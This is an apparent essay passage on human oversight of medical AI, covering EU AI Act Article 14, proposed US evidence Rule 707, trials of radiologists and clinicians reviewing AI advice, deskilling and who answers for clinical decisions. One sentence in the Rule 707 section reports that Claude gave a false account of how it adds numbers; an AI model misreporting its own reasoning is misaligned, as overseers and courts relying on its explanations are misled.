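The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts the duty on developers. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is going wrong
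- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override what it recommends
- interrupt it safely.

Article 14 is strictest about systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. As *EU AI Act human oversight* explains, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act sets no number for any other use, so a hospital could have one radiologist oversee the mammogram system, even where two used to read every scan.

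None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but did not change the wording of Article 14. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. The requirements will apply to stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and education, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The list also includes systems that help judges research the law and apply it to a case. For AI in products that the EU already regulates for safety, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The National Law Review places medical devices in this group, and these would normally include software that reads mammograms.

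The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is unusual because it concerns the overseer's psychology as well as the machine. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines what the duty means legally and argues that effective safeguards will need more research on how people work with AI. Awareness may not be enough, since a radiologist who knows about automation bias may still find a patch more suspicious once the software has marked it, just as someone who knows that two lines in an optical illusion are the same length still sees one as longer.

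### AI output as evidence in court

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, expert testimony in American federal courts must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The rule covers an expert who uses AI to reach her opinion, but it doesn't clearly cover AI output that a lawyer presents without an expert, for example through a technician who ran a face-recognition program but doesn't know how it works.

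Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same standards to the output itself. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the drafting committee's example, a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a doctor missed something.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided in May, after six months of public comment, not to advance the proposal, which may never become law. The committee rewrote the draft and plans to have specialists in AI and law examine it in autumn 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version could take effect for more than three years. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer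 analysis. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, told the committee that lawyers are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The draft rule shows what a group of judges and lawyers would want to know before letting a jury hear machine-generated evidence. Under the new version, whoever offers the evidence would normally have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. The judge would consider whether the training data represented the relevant population, whether anyone had tested the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators had examined it. A doctor has to ask much the same questions before relying on a system's record.

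The committee also thinks judges should usually exclude the output of systems whose workings nobody can explain. But an expert could overcome this problem by describing how developers trained the system and showing, for instance through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. On this approach, an explanation matters because it is evidence of reliability, and good enough test results can take its place. London, Durán and Jongsma take a similar view of medical AI.

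The drafts also bear on whether AI output is more like testimony or an instrument reading. The first version, which UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces, covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of basic scientific instruments. So the committee saw a difference between a thermometer and a program that gives something like an expert's opinion. It also recognised that lawyers can't cross-examine a program as they can an expert. The committee suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

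A chatbot would answer a lawyer's questions, but its answers might not reveal how it reached its conclusion. Claude, for example, has given a false account of how it adds numbers. Human experts also misreport their reasoning, but they testify under oath and risk punishment if they lie.

### A reviewer without experience

None of these rules mentions consciousness. Rule 707 would require reliability, while the FDA's exemption and Article 14 require that people be able to check or override the machine. But the rules do assume human beings. Health professionals under the FDA's exemption must have a licence or something similar, and the AI Act requires oversight by "natural persons", the legal term for humans. Someone might conclude that the law implicitly requires a conscious reviewer.

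Suppose a hospital unknowingly employed a zombie radiologist, who behaved like any other radiologist but had no conscious experience. She would do everything the rules require of a reviewer, including reading the software's documentation, overriding a bad score and answering a lawyer's questions, and she would lose her licence if she was negligent. A conscious person with no medical training could do almost none of this. For the rules to work, a reviewer must be competent, have the power to override the software and have something to lose. The rules require a human because, so far, only humans have met all three conditions.

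### Whether radiologists catch the software's mistakes

In the Swedish MASAI trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues tested AI in real breast screening by randomly assigning more than 105,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as usual. In the other, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The radiologists could see the AI's score, and they decided which women to recall. The team published the results in stages between 2023 and 2026.

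| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, though some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. A better test is how many cancers appeared between screenings, since these include the ones that screening missed. Slightly fewer appeared with AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to show that the AI-supported method was not much worse.

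The trial is strong evidence that the method as a whole is reliable, but much weaker evidence that radiologists can catch the software's mistakes, because it measured the combined performance of the radiologists and the software. The AI also did more than advise, since it determined how many people would look at each scan.

In an experiment published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms on a standard scale, and showed them a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

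The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not readings with and without AI, so it can't show exactly how many errors the advice caused. But the gap is very large, and these radiologists would have looked like ideal reviewers under either the American or the European rules, because they had the scan in front of them and the training to read it.

### When the advice is wrong on purpose

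Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) measured how clinicians performed with and without AI. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians saw some cases without AI, some with advice from a standard model and some with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers also randomly assigned some clinicians to see an explanation, which was an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly influenced the AI.

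Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Standard AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with explanations. Biased advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations. Clinicians should have been able to tell from the explanations that something was wrong with the biased advice, but the explanations reduced the loss in accuracy by about 2 points, a difference that could easily have been chance.

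These figures give a rough idea of how often a system can be biased before its advice does more harm than good. If a share *b* of the advice is biased and the rest is standard, the gains and losses balance when

2.9(1 − *b*) = 11.3*b*

*b* = 2.9 / 14.2 ≈ 0.20

Without explanations, the advice would do more harm than good if more than about a fifth of it was biased. With explanations, the calculated threshold is about a third. Clinicians might be more careful with real patients, and the FDA recommends giving doctors much more information than a highlighted X-ray. But the experiment undermines the assumption that doctors will spot a bad recommendation once they can see what it is based on.

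Training may not solve the problem either. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with help from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no planted errors. The trial was small, and three errors in six cases is far more than a doctor would normally meet. Doctors who see errors more rarely might be more suspicious of each one, or might stop looking for them.

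A doctor can also be wrong when she and the AI agree. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rosenbacke and colleagues on "false confirmation", in which an AI system repeats a doctor's mistake and she becomes surer of it. Estimates of how often this happens range from 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the doctor and the system are. Explanations from the AI made little difference. A rule that tells doctors to override bad advice doesn't help here, because the doctor thinks the advice is right.

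### Doctors with language models

Doctors can gain from AI advice even if they are poor at catching its errors, as long as the errors are rare enough. In a randomised trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2025, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. The half who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the others and spent about two minutes longer on each case.

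The doctors with GPT-4 scored within one point of GPT-4 alone, though the trial was too small to rule out a difference of several points in either direction. The cases were also written down in advance, and someone had chosen which symptoms to mention. With a real patient, much of a doctor's skill goes into finding those facts, so the similar scores don't show that a doctor's review adds nothing.

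Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to primary care clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a tool based on a language model that checked their notes in the background and warned them of possible problems. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. But patients' reports of whether they felt better didn't differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, was a partner in the study.

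With the Nairobi tool, the clinician decides first and the machine reviews, which reverses the roles that the rules assume. This keeps her judgement independent, and she still has her own diagnosis if the tool misses something. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) recommends a similar arrangement. It criticises most "decision support" for presenting doctors with finished conclusions that compete with their own judgement, and calls for tools that help with the reasoning instead.

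Sokol and colleagues give an example from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two patients may have identical readings at noon, although one is recovering and the other is getting worse. A program given only the noon readings makes the same prediction for both. A tool that showed how each patient had changed since the morning would give the doctor useful information, whether or not it also offered a conclusion.

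### Whether doctors lose the skill

Even good reviewers may get worse if they rely on AI every day. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared only colonoscopies performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

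The study wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors who had used AI with doctors who hadn't, so something else may have changed. The centres performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, and busy doctors may look less carefully. In that period, doctors also found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, lower than the rate before AI arrived. Lost skill alone wouldn't easily explain that, since the AI was there to help. The result justifies testing Lange's worry about expertise atrophy properly, but it doesn't yet confirm it.

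If the effect is real, the people who have the power to override a system under Article 14 may no longer know when to use it.

### What obstetricians and midwives want from AI

For *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024) interviewed eight obstetricians and five midwives in England about a proposed AI system for births, whose output clinicians like them would have to review. Staff already monitor the baby's heartbeat and the mother's contractions to decide whether to intervene, for instance by caesarean section. The system, still in development, would combine those readings with other clinical facts to estimate the risk.

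The interviewees wanted accuracy above all, but also quick results, evidence that the system improved outcomes, and openness about how its developers had built it. They didn't care much what kind of institution the developers worked for. None of these preferences concerns whether the system understands childbirth, so in Durán and Jongsma's terms, they were asking for a reliable instrument.

They still regarded themselves as the authorities. One obstetrician said that AI which had proved more accurate than people would give him some confidence, but that nobody could rely on it completely. If a case went to court, he added, "you can't say, 'Oh the computer told me it's okay.'" He kept the final say partly because he would have to answer for the decision. Being accountable gives him a reason to make sure he agrees with the decision, but it doesn't show that his judgement is better than the machine's.

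The interviewees also wanted the system to consider the whole clinical picture, including the mother's temperature, her risk factors and the progress of labour. This would probably make it more accurate, but staff would have fewer reasons to override it because it would already have considered most of what they knew. One midwife mentioned noticing when a patient she knows well seems slightly different, which would be harder to enter into a machine.

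The study had only thirteen participants, too few to represent a profession, and none of them had used the system they were discussing. It was also part of the project developing that system. Still, it suggests that strict preemption would be hard to introduce on a maternity ward even if the calculations supported it.

### Whether only a conscious agent can answer for a decision

The obstetrician assumed that a person has to answer in court. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that nothing else could. They rely on the work of Edmund Pellegrino, who thought that medicine has a morality of its own because doctors publicly commit themselves to the good of their patients. Their argument is roughly this:

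1. Only a moral agent can be responsible for a clinical decision.
2. A moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and take responsibility for what it does.
3. AI systems do none of these things.
4. So AI systems can't be responsible for clinical decisions.

The word "consciously" has two meanings here. We often say that someone acted consciously if she knew what she was doing and could have explained it. That is mostly a matter of access consciousness, which a zombie doctor would have. The argument requires experience only if "consciously" means more than this.

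Omeljančiuk and colleagues give a further reason, which is that a doctor must respond to the patient as someone who is suffering, and a machine can't. Patients want this from a doctor, but a surgeon who feels nothing for her patient at the end of a long night is still responsible if she leaves a swab inside him. So her responsibility doesn't depend on what she feels at the time, although it might depend on her being *able* to feel something.

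The best argument that only a conscious agent can answer for a decision is based on blame. When we blame people, we expect them to be capable of guilt, and when we punish them, we expect them to mind. If a machine experiences nothing, destroying it for a mistake that harmed a patient would punish nobody. The argument is a good one if answering for a decision means deserving blame for it.

But courts also hold people and organisations liable for decisions in ways that don't depend on guilt. A hospital may have to pay damages for a nurse's negligence, though nobody thinks the hospital itself feels remorse. A manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product even if no one was careless. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 2026, treat software as a product. Liability rules like these are meant to compensate victims and give companies a reason to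 prevent harm, and neither purpose requires the organisation that pays to have conscious experience.

An organisation is always run by conscious people, who lose money when it pays, so the example doesn't show that liability could work in a world without consciousness. Liability for AI advice doesn't depend on showing that, because there are conscious people behind a diagnostic program too, and a court can hold them responsible without deciding whether the program is a moral agent.

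In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge accepted that lawyers may use reliable AI, but held them responsible for checking what they file. Checking would have been easy in that case, because anyone can look up whether a decision exists. A radiologist would find it much harder to check an AI's score on a mammogram, so it is less fair to treat her failure to catch an error in the same way.

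### What liability leaves out

Compensation doesn't cover everything a patient might want from an answer. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, discuss "responsibility gaps", cases in which an AI system's decision wrongs someone and nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. The usual worry is that nobody can be blamed, but a doctor who has lost control of the decision may also be unable to justify it to her patient or meet her own professional standards. A woman whose cancer the hospital missed could receive an insurance payment and still not learn why nobody recalled her.

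Pozzi and Santoni de Sio defend a theory of meaningful human control with two conditions. The whole arrangement of people and technology must respond to the relevant people's reasons and values, and at least one person in it must understand what the technology can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it. Putting someone in a position to press a button isn't enough. Control can also be shared among developers, doctors, patients and the managers who decide how doctors must use the system.

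The theory fits the trials better than a simple demand for a human reviewer does. In the MASAI trial, the people who designed the procedure, rather than the radiologist who read a low-scoring scan, controlled whether a colleague would read it too. They also had the data to judge whether the procedure was safe. If a hospital adopts the procedure and cancers go unnoticed, its managers should be able to explain why they thought one reader was enough.

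Mussie (2026), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, warns that in African health systems, human oversight of AI can remain in place formally but lose its substance. Specialists there are often scarce, and many AI tools are built on data that poorly represent local patients. The World Health Organization wants humans to stay in full control of medical decisions, but a health worker with no specialist to consult may have little choice but to follow the software. She may then be accountable for reasoning she neither produced nor controlled.

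Omeljančiuk and colleagues agree that control has to be real, and they want to forbid hospitals from forcing doctors to follow a machine. They also accept that a doctor fails in her duty if she refuses, without justification, to use a tool that good evidence shows reduces errors. Following Pellegrino, they separate what may be wrong with a patient and what doctors could do about it from what doctors *should* do. A tool's accuracy doesn't settle what doctors should do for a particular patient, because that depends partly on the patient's values.

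A doctor could defer to a program about whether there is a tumour and still be the right person to discuss whether to operate. The conclusion that AI can't be epistemically superior to a doctor's reasoning therefore doesn't follow.

Responsibility should also depend on what a reviewer could realistically have noticed. In Dratsch's experiment, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the software's suggestion was wrong. If a hospital knows this and still relies on one radiologist to catch the software's errors, it shouldn't blame her alone when she misses one.
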